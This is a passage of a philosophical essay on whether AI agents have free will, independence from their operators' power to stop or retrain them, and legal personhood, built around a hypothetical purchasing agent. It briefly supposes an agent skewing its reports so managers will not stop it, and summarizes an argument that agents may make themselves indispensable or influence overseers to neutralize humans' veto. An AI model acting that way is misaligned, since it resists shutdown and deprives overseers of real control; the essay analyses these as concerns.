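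Agents of this kind set themselves goals, break them into plans and adjust the plans in response to feedback. If Voyager stopped digging to make a better tool, we would naturally say that it wanted some material, could have kept digging, and made the tool because that would work better. This explanation refers to a goal, an alternative and a state that made the difference. According to *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Aalto University's announcement of the study, Martela thinks that to understand and predict the latest agents, we need to assume they have free will.

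Voyager is the stronger case because researchers can test it. If its plans change sensibly when they alter its inventory or surroundings, that supports the claim that its goals and information control its actions. Spitenik does not exist, so it can only illustrate what the three conditions would imply for a drone with certain abilities.

List regards Martela's approach as broadly consistent with his own but notes two differences. List offers a framework for deciding whether an AI system has free will, but does not claim that current systems have it. He also rejects Martela's distinction between "functional" and "physical" free will, because it might suggest that the functional kind is inferior. In his view, free will exists only at the level of agents, so there is no physical kind.

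### Chess programs and thermostats

If Voyager has free will, a chess program might seem to have it too. It evaluates every legal move and picks the one that scores best, which sounds like choosing between options in pursuit of a goal. The thermostat raises the same problem because we can also describe it as acting on beliefs and wants. If such simple devices meet List's conditions, the conditions are too weak.

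List replies that we should attribute free will to a system only if treating it as a choosing agent explains it clearly better than the alternatives do. A thermostat is easy to explain as a mechanism. He argues that a chess program is a rule that takes each board position to the next, so we can describe it without mentioning choice. For a sufficiently complex AI system, such an explanation may be impossible in practice.

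This deals with the thermostat but is less convincing for chess. List admits in a footnote that if we need the program's scoring system to state the rule, we may not have removed the idea of choice. It is also unclear whose practice matters. The purchasing agent is a far more complicated rule from input text to output text, and better tools might one day let engineers explain it without mentioning goals. It would be odd if the agent lost its free will because the engineers got better tools. List can reply, as he does about agency, that the usefulness of an explanation is only evidence, so the engineers would have discovered that the agent never had free will. But then any present verdict about such agents should be tentative.

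### Revising one's own ends

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by two philosophers of science in Tehran, argues that List's conditions describe something less than free will. The paper distinguishes three levels:

1. Functional autonomy is the flexible pursuit of fixed ends without human intervention at the time. Self-driving cars and language models doing routine tasks have it.
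2. Robust free will also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate ends in the light of one's values.
3. Moral responsibility further requires sensitivity to norms and the ability to reflect on reasons.

On this view, robust free will requires consciousness, because nothing matters to a being that has no experiences, and it also requires emotions such as guilt and pride. The paper cites experiments in which people credited robots with free will only if they presumed the robots were conscious. It concludes that no current AI system has more than functional autonomy, and warns that List's looser use of "free will" would let developers escape blame by claiming the system made the decision.

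The requirement of revisable ends picks out a real difference, since the purchasing agent can change its mind about a supplier but has no values by which it could reject the goal of keeping the firm supplied. But the requirement may be too strict as a condition for free will in general. The mother who cannot stop wanting her child to be safe can still choose freely between two schools. List also allows free will to come in degrees, so he could treat the ability to revise one's ends as part of a richer kind of free will.

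The argument about consciousness is less secure. List holds that consciousness and free will are separate. We can conceive of a being that chooses and controls its actions without experiencing anything, and of a passive machine that has experiences but controls nothing. The experiments measure how people use the term "free will", which doesn't settle whether they are right. The critique would need to show that a system must feel something to revise its ends, not only that people feel something when they revise theirs.

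*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* also objects that List treats agent-level descriptions as convenient summaries with no causal force. This misreads him, because his third condition requires the states described at that level to make the difference to what the agent does.

List explicitly separates free will from moral responsibility. He thinks that great apes plausibly have free will but that animals largely lack the capacity for moral thought that responsibility requires. His account would not support a developer who said "the system decided, not us". Free will in an agent would not excuse the people around it either. If a firm puts an untrained clerk in charge of buying chemicals, the firm is at fault for what happens even though the clerk has free will. It is still reasonable to worry that developers will evade blame, because people do connect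 free will with responsibility. Martela suggests that responsibility may move from developers to AI agents, although he accepts that free will is not enough for responsibility.

### If nobody has free will

Some philosophers deny that even human beings have free will. Caruso accepts that people pursue goals, make choices of a kind and sometimes act because of their intentions, but he denies that this makes anyone truly deserve praise or blame. He argues that our characters come from genes, parents and circumstances we did not choose, and that any effort to improve our characters depends on the character and luck we already have.

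List thinks someone can be responsible for an act without being responsible for everything that led to it. A judge may take a bank robber's hard childhood into account. But if the robber intended the robbery, could have done otherwise and was in control, List sees no reason to deny that he acted freely.

The psychologist Cory Clark, the other critic in the debate, accepts goals and intentions but not alternative possibilities. If someone chooses tea over coffee, social scientists look for causes such as upbringing, price or the time of day. They would regard a choice that nothing caused as noise. List replies that she, like Caruso, has confused having options with acting at random. The price of coffee can explain why someone chose tea only if coffee was also available.

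Another of Caruso's arguments applies more directly to software. He imagines neuroscientists who use a device in Elizabeth's brain to give her the desires and intentions that lead her to steal a library book. She does what she wants, but she does not seem blameworthy. He argues that ordinary causes beyond our control are no different in the relevant respects. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) describes two kinds of reply. A defender of free will can say that manipulation by another agent differs from ordinary causes, or that Elizabeth is free and responsible despite the manipulation.

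The choice of reply matters for the purchasing agent because a developer deliberately trained it, whereas nobody designed the causes that shaped a human clerk. If Elizabeth is unfree because someone else deliberately shaped her, the agent may lack free will even though the clerk has it. However, the neuroscientists control Elizabeth at the moment she acts, whereas the developer's training is more like an upbringing in that it ends before the agent compares any prices.

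If Caruso is right about people, the purchasing agent and the clerk both lack the kind of free will that would make them deserve blame. But the two programs from earlier would still differ, because one would switch to B when B cut its price and the other would keep buying from A.

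## Freedom that someone else can withdraw

On a normal night, the purchasing agent can order from any of four suppliers or order nothing, because no one at the firm interferes. But an employee who disliked what the agent was doing could block a supplier or switch the agent off without giving a reason. So far we have judged the agent's freedom of action by what would happen if its model's output called for a certain order. Some political philosophers would say this test misses the most important fact, that the agent's options last only as long as the firm wants them to.

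### The kindly master

Their standard example is a slave with a kindly master. The master rarely gives orders, so the slave decides when to get up, what to work at and whom to visit. Roman masters could even let a slave trade with a fund of money. But the law lets the master do more or less as he pleases, and he could take back the fund or start whipping the slave tomorrow. The philosopher Philip Pettit tells the Roman version in Mounk's interview *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, where the master is also so gullible that the slave can easily outwit him. The Romans still considered the slave unfree, because everything he did depended on the master's permission.

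If freedom is just the absence of interference, this slave has a good deal of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* points out some odd consequences of this view. A slave who learned to please his master would become freer as he got better at it. A colony that a distant empire barely governed would lose freedom by winning independence if its new government passed more laws than the empire had. Joseph Priestley, by contrast, argued in 1769 that the American colonists were in servitude, however light their taxes, because a power that could make them pay one penny could make them pay their last.

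Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner conclude that freedom is the absence of domination. Their view is called republican because it goes back to writers on the Roman and later republics. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) quotes Pettit's definition, under which someone dominates another person to the extent that they can interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. This power counts as domination even if nobody uses it. In Pettit's image, a free person needs open doors and no doorkeeper who could close them with little or no penalty.

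The kindly master dominates a slave he never stops from doing anything. Interference without domination is also possible. Suppose Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only on a day's notice, even if she begs for it sooner. If he refuses her a drink that evening, he interferes with her choice, but he does not dominate her, because he is following her instructions and has to answer to her for it.

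### Kant, List and Valentini

Valentini's *Kant, Ripstein, and the Circle of Freedom* discusses an older version of the idea, Kant's description of freedom between people as "independence from being constrained by another's choice". This freedom differs from Kantian autonomy, which even a prisoner can have. A future language model might be able to examine its goals and reject them on principle, but it would still depend on the choice of whoever could switch it off.

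List and Valentini's *Freedom as independence* (2016) defends a view between the republican one and the view that freedom is non-interference. According to a blog post about the article, Philosophical Disquisitions' *Understanding Freedom as Independence* (2016), they sort theories of freedom by two questions. Is it enough that constraints are absent in the actual situation, or must they also be absent in others that could easily arise? Do all relevant constraints count, or only arbitrary ones?

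| | All relevant constraints count | Only arbitrary or unjustified constraints count |
|---|---|---|
| Absent in the actual situation | Freedom as non-interference | The theories of Robert Nozick and Ronald Dworkin |
| Absent across a range of situations | Freedom as independence | Republican freedom |

They think a theory of freedom should identify the constraints that need justification and roughly fit how people speak. They reject the top row because the kindly master's power needs justification even if he never uses it, and most people would call his slave unfree. They reject the right-hand column because a court has to justify imprisoning a murderer even when it is right to do so, and it would be strange to call the murderer free while he is in prison.

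Pettit calls a power arbitrary if it is not forced to follow the interests that people themselves avow, and he denies that "arbitrary" is a moral term. List and Valentini reply that almost every law goes against someone's avowed interests, such as those of a person who would rather not pay tax. To say that a democratic government does not dominate this person, Pettit has to treat some interests as legitimate and others as not, which is a moral judgement.

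### The same options without the independence

The difference between having an option and having it independently is easy to state formally. Let m stand for what the firm wants on a given night, and O(m) for the set of acts that would succeed if the agent selected them. Let m₀ be what the firm actually wants, and M the range of things it could easily want, including m₀. Then an act x is

open now if x is in O(m₀)

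open independently if x is in O(m) for every m in M

Any act open independently is also open now, but not every act open now is open independently. For the purchasing agent, M might include these four cases.

| What the firm wants (m) | Acts open to the agent, O(m) |
|---|---|
| To leave the agent alone, as it does now | Order from A, B, C or D, or order nothing |
| To block supplier B | Order from A, C or D, or order nothing |
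| To block everyone except B | Order from B, or order nothing |
| To switch the agent off | None |

The agent has five options tonight, all in the top row. No act appears in every row, so the agent has no options independently of the firm. The number of options, in bits or otherwise, depends only on the top row.

Our earlier account of freedom of action also depended on what would happen if the model's output named a different supplier, but it varied only the agent's output and kept everyone else's wishes fixed. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* quotes Pettit's requirement that interference stay absent when we also vary what other people want us to do.

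A software agent can learn what its managers will cancel, much as the slave learns his master's moods. Suppose the firm gives the agent a record of the orders that managers have cancelled, and the agent begins to avoid orders of that kind. Cancellations might fall from one order in fifty to one in five hundred. If independence is measured by how long the agent runs before anyone steps in, it is now ten times as independent. Its buying may have improved too, but the firm can still cancel any order it could cancel before.

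An agent can also have few options, even if nobody can take them away. This was true of the spacecraft with the broken radio, whose software could only point an antenna at Earth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a human equivalent, a community whose fixed and well-known rules govern every detail of life. Its members are not at another person's mercy, but they have almost nothing left to choose. Most people would not want to live there, which is a good reason to assess an agent's options and its independence separately.

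### An agent that others can stop or retrain

We can now set out the argument that no such agent is independent:

1. An agent is independent only if its options do not depend on what somebody else happens to want.
2. If others may stop or retrain an agent at will, they could easily come to want to, and then they would.
3. Stopping or retraining an agent takes away its options.
4. Therefore, no agent that others may stop or retrain at will is independent.

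Premise 1 is true of only one kind of independence. The purchasing agent works without supervision even though the firm could easily stop it, and it may also judge suppliers' claims independently. Even for the kind of independence that fits the premise, the premise should specify whose wishes matter, since the firm can stop the agent but a supplier can't.

The word "may" in premise 2 can refer to a right or to an ability, and the thief who had the weather program's password had only the ability. A firm could also promise its customers never to switch an agent off while keeping a switch that works. Ability matters more for this argument, because the firm could break its promise and stop the agent just as effectively. But the consequences of stopping an agent can make that ability hard to use. A company whose warehouses would all halt within an hour could switch off its ordering agent, but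 it would have strong reasons not to. The purchasing agent's firm could stop its agent more easily, since it would only have to buy its own paper.

Premise 3 is true of stopping. Retraining is a harder case, because we concluded earlier that a trained disposition is usually part of an agent's character and not a constraint on it. If the developer retrained the agent to prefer recycled paper, it would still have the same five options but would choose among them differently.

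It would be odd if this made the power to retrain an agent harmless to its independence. A master who could hypnotise his slave into wanting whatever the master wanted would have more power over him than one who only had a whip. The argument therefore needs two versions, one for the power to stop an agent, which makes its options depend on someone else's choice, and one for the power to retrain it, which does the same to its selections. Kant's phrase arguably covers both, since an agent is not really independent of another's choice if that choice can determine what the agent chooses. If premise 1 is widened to include both powers, the conclusion holds for the purchasing agent, which is not independent of the firm's power or the developer's.

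### Ferreira on mandates and owners

João Dias Ferreira reaches a different verdict on some agents in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (September 2026). The paper classifies agents by whether anyone holds a mandate over them. A mandate is a record of what an agent may do on a principal's behalf. The principal creates it by an act of authorisation and can revoke it. Writing J for the mandate, an agent is

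autonomous if J = ∅, and delegated if J ≠ ∅

where ∅ means that there is no mandate. Who owns the agent makes no difference, and neither, as we saw, does the origin of its goals. A car that drives itself is delegated if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip, even if it needs no help on the road. The purchasing agent is delegated for the same reason. Ferreira's example of an autonomous agent is one that plays a game against itself.

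But the game player also has an owner, which Ferreira defines as whoever keeps an agent running and can suspend it or shut it down. A company may therefore be able to end the game player's existence at any time, even though the agent still counts as autonomous. By List and Valentini's standard, the agent is in the position of a slave whose master has no work for him.

The classification seems less paradoxical once revoking a mandate is distinguished from shutting an agent down. Revoking a mandate ends the agent's authority to act for somebody, while shutting the agent down ends its operation. Different parties can hold these powers. If a software vendor runs an agent for a customer, the customer can withdraw the agent's authority to spend the customer's money, and the vendor can turn off the server. The distinction also helps settle who is responsible for what the agent does. The principal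 is responsible when the agent acts under a mandate, and the owner is responsible when it acts without one. Ferreira wants every agent, including autonomous ones, to have an identifiable owner who can shut it down.

| | Someone can shut it down | Nobody can shut it down |
|---|---|---|
| Someone holds a mandate | The purchasing agent | A spacecraft out of contact, whose controllers still have authority over it |
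| Nobody holds a mandate | A game player on its owner's server | An agent that copies itself between computers after its only principal has died |

"Autonomous" describes the whole bottom row, while "independent of another's power" describes the right-hand column. The two terms would mean the same thing only if owners never used a shutdown switch to get what they wanted.

An owner could easily start giving orders, however, for example by announcing that the game player will keep running only if it tries riskier openings. Ferreira would probably say that this owner has become a principal, because an owner who records goals for an agent and keeps the authority to override them counts as one. But then any owner can turn an autonomous agent into a delegated one by starting to give orders. As in the case of the kindly master, the agent is autonomous only for as long as the owner refrains. "An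 agent without a principal" would be a better name for the category, because it leaves open whether the agent is in anyone's power.

### Does anyone meet the requirement?

Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”*, argue that List and Valentini's standard is so strict that nobody has ever been free by it. They rewrite the passage about the kindly master to be about Mark, an ordinary man who wants to take a nap. His wife could easily stab him with a kitchen knife while he slept. She almost certainly won't, but whether she does depends only on her decision, just as a whipping depends only on the master's. If the slave is unfree because of what his master could decide, Mark is not free to take a nap. Any driver could likewise run over a pedestrian, and any waiter could poison a customer. Because a dead person can do nothing, by this standard nobody is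 free to do anything.

List and Valentini allow that independence could come in degrees, but Carter and Shnayderman reply that Mark's safety is no more robust than the slave's. Any standard low enough to make Mark free would make the slave free too. Moen, in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, also concludes that freedom as independence is impossible, though he thinks republican freedom might be possible.

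Carter and Shnayderman instead weigh each possible interference by its probability, so a person is less free to do something the more likely others are to stop an attempt. This explains much of what is wrong with the slave's situation. He is usually more likely than other people to be interfered with, and he cannot annoy his master and still keep all his other options. They accept that a slave whose master would almost certainly never interfere has considerable freedom, but they consider such a master unrealistic.

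Software can realistically have such a master. Suppose the firm stops the purchasing agent on one night in a thousand, and a cleaner accidentally unplugs it on one night in a thousand. The firm and the cleaner then reduce its freedom equally according to the probability measure, which correctly reflects how likely tonight's order is to go through. But a cleaner who kept unplugging the agent would soon lose the job, whereas the firm could choose to stop it every night, and nobody could object on the agent's behalf.

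Pettit's definition accounts for this difference because it requires that the person with power could interfere with impunity. Mark's wife would go to prison if she stabbed him, so she does not dominate him. Carter and Shnayderman object that being stabbed in the back clearly takes away freedom whether or not the attacker gets away with it. That is true of an actual stabbing, but it is less clear that the mere possibility of one should count as a loss of freedom. The impunity requirement also explains why we worry more about masters than about spouses who could stab us.

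Some strange cases remain even if domination requires impunity. Gerald Gaus imagined a former Soviet general in Ukraine who secretly kept some nuclear missiles in working order as a hobby. Nobody could have stopped him from firing them, so the republican view seems to imply that people who had never heard of him became freer when he gave up the missiles. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* accepts this result and treats it as a sign that the institutions meant to control such weapons had failed. It also reports that Pettit limits the requirement by counting a power that somebody might acquire only if they are likely enough to acquire it, though a power they already hold counts however unlikely they are to use it.

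With this limit, the requirement is demanding but possible to meet, and it gives a sensible result for the purchasing agent. The firm's power counts because it already has the switch, while a hacker's power counts only if a break-in is likely.

### Power under rules

If domination requires power that someone can use at will, rules might end domination without removing the switch. Pettit makes this point about employment. An employer who may fire workers without cause can intimidate them, because losing a job is costly. Pettit wants the law to require a procedure under which the employer could still dismiss a bad worker but would have to show a reason.

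The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that power can be predictable and still arbitrary, since an experienced slave can predict his master quite well. It gives two accounts of what makes power non-arbitrary. On the procedural account, effective rules known to everyone concerned must reliably control it. On the democratic account, the people subject to the power must control it, directly or indirectly.

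Suppose the firm lets employees stop the purchasing agent only if they suspect fraud and write down why. If the firm can drop this rule whenever it becomes inconvenient, the rule constrains the employees but not the firm. A rule enforced by an outside regulator would come closer to satisfying the procedural account. Such a rule would probably exist to protect suppliers or shareholders, but it could still limit what people do to the agent.

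The democratic account is harder to satisfy. The agent would need some influence over the rule, and being able to output a complaint is not enough. Someone would have to be obliged to respond to the complaint, and the complaint would have to express an interest of the agent's own. Because the firm set the agent's goal, a message from the agent asking to keep running so that it can buy paper would express the firm's interest at least as much as the agent's.

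For List and Valentini, none of this makes the agent independent. A constraint that follows good rules is still a constraint, as it is for the justly imprisoned murderer. Under the regulator's rule, the agent's freedom to act would still depend on whether somebody suspected fraud. An agent can therefore be free of domination without being independent, and a company could describe such an agent accurately by saying that the company may stop it only for stated reasons.

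### Whom domination wrongs

The claims so far describe who can do what to the agent. Whether anyone wrongs the agent by having such power is a separate, moral question. An engineer who finds the switch can confirm that the firm can stop the purchasing agent at will, but no inspection of the switch or the software could settle whether the firm wrongs the agent by keeping that switch.

The language of freedom can blur this distinction. List and Valentini call their conception non-moral because even a justified constraint makes someone unfree. But they count a constraint as a source of unfreedom only if it needs justification. If nobody owes the purchasing agent a justification, switching it off probably does not make it unfree in their sense. For software, it is safer to say that the agent is in the firm's power, which is true whatever the agent's moral standing.

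Animals are a useful comparison because people have power over many of them, and few people think animals have the same moral standing as adult humans. Schmidt (2015), in *Why Animals have an Interest in Freedom*, distinguishes three kinds of freedom. Psychological freedom is acting on desires that are authentically one's own. Opportunity freedom is the range of options open to someone. Status freedom, which includes republican freedom, is a social standing in relation to others. In Schmidt's view, only opportunity freedom plausibly applies to animals. A lion in the wild literally has more of it than a lion in a cage. But it is hard to see why a lion should care about its status, or about a power over it that nobody ever uses.

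Schmidt still thinks that animals' options matter, even if freedom is only a means to other good things for them. Someone who wants to be a teacher has reason to prefer ten possible careers to one, because she may later want something she cannot yet foresee. Schmidt argues that some reasons of this kind also apply to animals. The purchasing agent's options have a similar value, since nobody knows which supplier will be cheapest in March, but the firm benefits from them rather than the agent.

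Status might matter to a person and not to a lion because domination changes how people behave and feel. Pettit's test for domination is whether people can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference. Even a slave who is never whipped has reason to flatter his master and hide what he thinks. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated". A lion can fear a keeper who has hurt it, but it cannot resent a gentle keeper's legal right to hurt it.

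This argument might prove too much, because a human baby cannot resent its status either, yet owning one would be wrong. One possible answer is that the baby will grow up to care. Another is that unchecked power is dangerous even to those who don't understand it, since a kind owner can die or sell to a cruel one. The second answer also applies to animals, so republican protections are useful to them even if status means nothing to them. Eze Paez goes further, arguing that republican freedom itself can benefit animals, although they lack free will. He starts from the claim that most animals live on terms that humans impose on them, according to *New publication*, a notice of his paper by the research group GREEA.

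Under either answer, the purchasing agent has a complaint only if something can go well or badly for it. It could still behave like the flattering slave. If its training rewarded continued operation, it might produce reports that made managers less likely to stop it. This would worry the firm's auditors, and it would show that the firm's power affected the agent's behaviour, but not that the power wronged the agent.

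*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) applies the republican view of freedom to protecting people from AI. Clark argues that a capable agent with a settled goal has an incentive to reduce the chance that humans will ever override it. It might do so without hurting anyone, for example by making itself indispensable or by influencing the people in charge. Humans would then formally keep their veto but never be able to use it. Clark says this would make them unfree on the republican view, even if the agent treated them well, because the veto would go unused for the agent's reasons instead of their own.

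The paper defines the human veto as one that people can use at any time and for any reason, which is a clear case of arbitrary power over the agent. Clark notes in a single bracketed remark that if the agent were the kind of being that republican freedom protects, the premise that makes its power over humans wrong would also make their power over it wrong. Clark leaves this open as a question about AI rights.

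One answer is that the premise protects only beings with a certain kind of standing. This is better than answering that humans made the agent, since a master who had bred his own slaves would dominate them just as much. Schmidt's remarks about animals suggest that a being with this standing must be able to care about its status, while Paez's view suggests a weaker requirement, that it be able to benefit from freedom. We have no good reason to think that the purchasing agent meets either requirement, so the firm's power over it, though real, probably does it no wrong.

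Someone who believed that a later agent met one of these requirements would not have to remove its off switch, because republicans object to power that nobody controls. If the firm had to give its reasons and an independent reviewer could overrule it, its power over the agent would be more like a court's power to imprison than a master's power to whip.

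## What the lack of legal personhood takes away

The firm has power over the purchasing agent because it can switch the agent off, and the agent has options because it has a payment tool and an email account. Neither depends on whether the law counts the agent as a person. Independence and freedom of action therefore seem to be matters of fact that legal status doesn't affect. Roman slavery is the best evidence for this claim, but it also exposes a weakness in it.

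### Slaves who ran businesses

In *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome* (SCL, 2008), the technology lawyer Andrew Katz describes how Roman law classed slaves as things. They could not own property, sue or be sued, yet they worked as shopkeepers, merchants, bankers and estate managers.

A Roman master could claim the benefit of a slave's contract, but at first a seller whom the slave failed to pay could not make the master pay. Heine and Quintavalla (2023), in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*, explain that sellers were reluctant to deal with other people's slaves until magistrates introduced six kinds of claim against the master.

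The best known of these claims concerned the *peculium*, a fund that a slave managed. It worked like this:

1. The master set aside money or other property, which could even include other slaves.
2. The slave traded with the fund, usually without consulting the master about each deal.
3. The master still owned the fund in law, though for most purposes people treated it as the slave's.
4. If the slave did not pay a debt, the creditor could sue the master for up to the value of the fund at the time of judgment, even if the master had forbidden the deal.

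Suppose a fund was worth 1,000 coins, and the slave owed 1,500 to a wine merchant and 500 to the master. The master could deduct his 500 first, which left at most 500 for the merchant. If the fund was trading stock and the master knew about the business, another remedy ranked him equally with the other creditors. Each would recover half of what he was owed, so the merchant would get 750 and the master 250.

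Creditors could sometimes claim more than the fund was worth. A master owed the whole debt if he had appointed the slave to run a ship or a shop, or had ordered the deal. If he had profited from a deal, he owed as much as he had gained.

These slaves had no legal personhood, but they worked unsupervised and had many options, which supports the claim that legal status does not affect an agent's independence or options. However, the new remedies gave sellers a reason to trade with slaves, which gave slaves more options although their status stayed the same. The law can therefore change what an agent can do without making it a person.

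The comparison with software becomes offensive if we take it much further, because the law was wrong to treat slaves, who were human beings, as things, but may well be right to treat software as a thing. Slaves also had wants of their own, and it became common for them to buy their freedom with the fund, which gave them a reason to trade well. Katz finds it hard to see how such an incentive could apply to software. The analogy helps only with the narrow question of how a legal system can enforce deals made through something it does not count as a person.

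### Contracts made by software

When the purchasing agent orders $200 of paper, the firm owes the supplier $200. This is a little puzzling, because a contract normally requires two parties who agree on terms and intend to be bound by them. Perhaps nobody at the firm knows about the order, and the agent cannot be a party.

Chopra and White, in *Artificial Agents*, compare five ways to explain such contracts. All five make the firm pay for an ordinary order, but they lead to different results when something goes wrong. Suppose a fault causes the agent to accept a $9,000 order by email, and the supplier knows about the $500 limit. The payment system would block the payment, but the supplier might still claim to have a contract.

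| How the law could treat the agent | Why the firm owes for ordinary orders | What happens to the $9,000 order |
|---|---|---|
| As a tool, like a telephone | Whatever the agent sends counts as coming from the firm | The firm owes the money but may recover it from the agent's designer |
| As the means of making a standing offer | The firm has offered to honour the deals its agent makes | The firm owes nothing if the supplier could not reasonably think it would agree |
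| As a sign of what the firm intends | The firm's conduct gave the supplier reason to think it agreed | The same |
| As a legal representative, but not a person | The firm gave the agent authority to order | The firm can refuse, and the supplier cannot sue the agent |
| As a legal representative and a person | The same | The firm can refuse, but the supplier can sue the agent |

Chopra and White conclude that the law does not need to treat agents as legal persons, because the other approaches already explain the contracts. Personhood would add only the supplier's right to sue the agent for exceeding its authority, and people seldom rely on that right even against human representatives. That right would also be worth little if the agent owned nothing. Someone would also have to decide which program was the person when several copies were running together.

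Chopra and White argue that something without legal personhood can commit others to a contract, as Roman slaves did for their masters. They also reject the objection that a firm cannot have agreed to terms that its agent settled autonomously, because an agent can be autonomous without being unpredictable. A good employee makes decisions the employer never hears about, but stays within limits that everyone understands. The difficult cases are those where the agent behaves erratically.

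At present, the law usually treats the agent as a tool. Powell reports in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, a computer program is an instrument of the person who uses it and cannot be a principal or a legal representative. Powell thinks this view suits simple automated programs but not systems that can respond to unexpected events, and argues that the law should recognise such systems as persons. This change would not affect who pays for the firm's ordinary paper orders.

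### Liberties and powers

Some acts exist only because the law gives them an effect. This is the case against the claim that legal status makes no difference, though that claim looks fairly strong so far. In 1913 the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld drew a distinction between liberties and legal powers that helps to identify these acts. Someone has a liberty to do something if they have no duty not to do it. A legal power, like the company's power to sign a lease, lets someone change legal relations.

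A person who lacks a liberty is prohibited from acting but can still act, while a person who lacks a power cannot produce the legal result whatever they do. For example, a trespasser has no liberty to cross a garden but can still walk across it. If the trespasser signs a document selling the garden to a friend, the friend ordinarily gets nothing, because the trespasser had no power to sell it.

This makes legal powers relevant to freedom of action. The purchasing agent can move money and write a promise, but it cannot own the money or legally bind itself to the promise. It loses some options, and when it takes others, the law treats its acts as the firm's.

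| Act | What the agent can do | Legal result | What happens to the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email a stranger | Send the email | The act needs no legal power | The agent keeps it |
| Buy $200 of paper | Place the order and pay | The firm owns the paper | The law credits it to the firm |
| Agree to a delivery date | Settle the terms | The agreement binds the firm and the supplier | The law credits it to the firm |
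| Keep a $20 discount for itself | Move $20 to another account, if it has access to one | The firm still owns the $20 | The agent lacks it |
| Promise in its own name to keep buying for a year | Write the promise | Nobody owes anything | The agent lacks it |

The agent can use an option even if the law attributes it to the firm. The agent's choice determines which supplier gains a right to payment, even though the firm has to pay. It can still bring about five results each night. It lacks only the options in which it would itself be the owner, the debtor or the person suing.

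Those missing options affect the agent's independence as well as its freedom. If a supplier offered a discount in return for a year's orders, the firm could accept through the agent, but the agent could not commit itself to the deal against the firm's wishes. Nor could it build up savings that the firm had no right to take. It might control an account because it alone had the password, but it would not own the money, because ownership includes being able to ask a court for the money's return.

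The claim that legal status makes no difference is therefore only partly true. Granting the agent personhood would not by itself change how often a manager checks its orders or how well it judges an advertisement, but it could add options that no improvement to the software could provide. Those options may not be worth anything to the agent, since it has no goals of its own to spend savings on.

### "It acted independently, so nobody is responsible"

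People sometimes draw a conclusion about responsibility from an agent's independence:

1. The agent placed the order without anyone directing or approving it.
2. Therefore, no human is responsible for the order.

The conclusion depends on a further premise, that people are responsible only for what they direct or approve. This is false as a general rule. A Roman master could owe money for a deal he had forbidden, and when employees act at work without asking and cause harm, their employers often have to pay. The firm chose to run the purchasing agent, gave it money and could have stopped it. The first statement is also only about supervision, and an agent that nobody supervises can still be in somebody's power.

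In a more careful version of the argument, responsibility should follow real control. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, accepts that we can hold developers, operators or owners responsible as long as they have at least indirect control. Once a system learns and pursues goals by itself, he argues, their responsibility becomes a formality. One of his examples is the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, in which he says trading programs interacted in ways nobody intended or could have prevented.

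This is a good reason not to blame the traders as if they had planned the crash, but a weaker reason to conclude that nobody should pay for the losses. A law can make whoever profits from a risky activity pay for the harm it causes, even if they took every reasonable precaution.

The missing premise is closer to the truth where the law requires a particular state of mind. Heine and Quintavalla imagine flight-booking systems that learn from one another to keep prices high. Cartel law requires an agreement, which normally involves people who meant to make one. If nobody did, it may be impossible to convict anyone. But Heine and Quintavalla also suggest a remedy based on Roman law, under which the systems' owners, having profited from the high prices, would have to compensate customers even if nobody was guilty of forming a cartel.

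Sometimes a responsible person exists but is hard to find. *How to Count AIs* describes a hypothetical case in which someone lets an AI app improve a slow internet connection. The app starts seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and no company admits to running the one that approved the connection. Even if an investigator cannot tell which agent acted or for whom, it may still have acted for someone.

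### Proposals for AI persons and companies

One response to these difficulties is to make the agent itself answerable. In February 2017, the European Parliament recommended considering whether the most sophisticated robots should eventually become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. According to *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against AI personhood, hundreds of AI and robotics experts signed an open letter condemning the idea, and later EU proposals dropped it. Brensing says the EU's AI Act treats AI systems as tools under human control.

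More recent proposals use companies instead. *How to Count AIs* proposes an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. Like an ordinary company, it would be a legal person. Its first AI manager would receive a digital key for signing the company's acts, and could give other agents narrower permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. A public register would record the human owners. The agents would have no separate legal identity, so the company could not escape a contract by arguing that one of them had exceeded its authority.

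The A-corp has two purposes. The register would let an injured person trace an agent's act to a human owner. The company's property would also give the agents a reason to obey the law, because a fine would leave them with less money to pursue their goals. The proposal assumes that agents act in ways that tend to achieve their goals, which is a substantial assumption even though it doesn't require them to fear punishment. A fine would not deter an agent that ignored the company's balance when making choices.

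Brensing similarly proposes that an AI system run a company with a fixed purpose, owned by a holding company that humans control. He argues that nobody would have to decide whether the system was conscious, and that people could reverse the arrangement if it went badly. He says a pilot using EU limited companies is under development.

The most common objection to AI personhood is that it would protect the companies that make or use AI. Ehrett lists this first among the likely consequences in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026) and argues that courts should treat AI as a tool and apply the ordinary law on defective products. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl likewise argue in *Responsible AI Agents* (2025) that AI agents should not have legal personhood, however much they resemble human agents, because humans are responsible for what AI agents do.

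This objection would be decisive against an electronic person that owned nothing, since its victims could sue it but collect no money. It is weaker against an A-corp, though still serious. Suppose an A-corp with $5,000 causes $100,000 of damage. Its owners could lose their whole stake, but the victim would still be $95,000 short. *How to Count AIs* replies that courts can already make owners pay personally in some cases, such as when they gave a company too little money or used it to hide a fraud. Owners also remain liable for wrongdoing they order. But the victim might still have to win a second argument in court to collect the rest, whereas a firm that ran the agent directly and was liable for the damage would owe the full $100,000 from the start.

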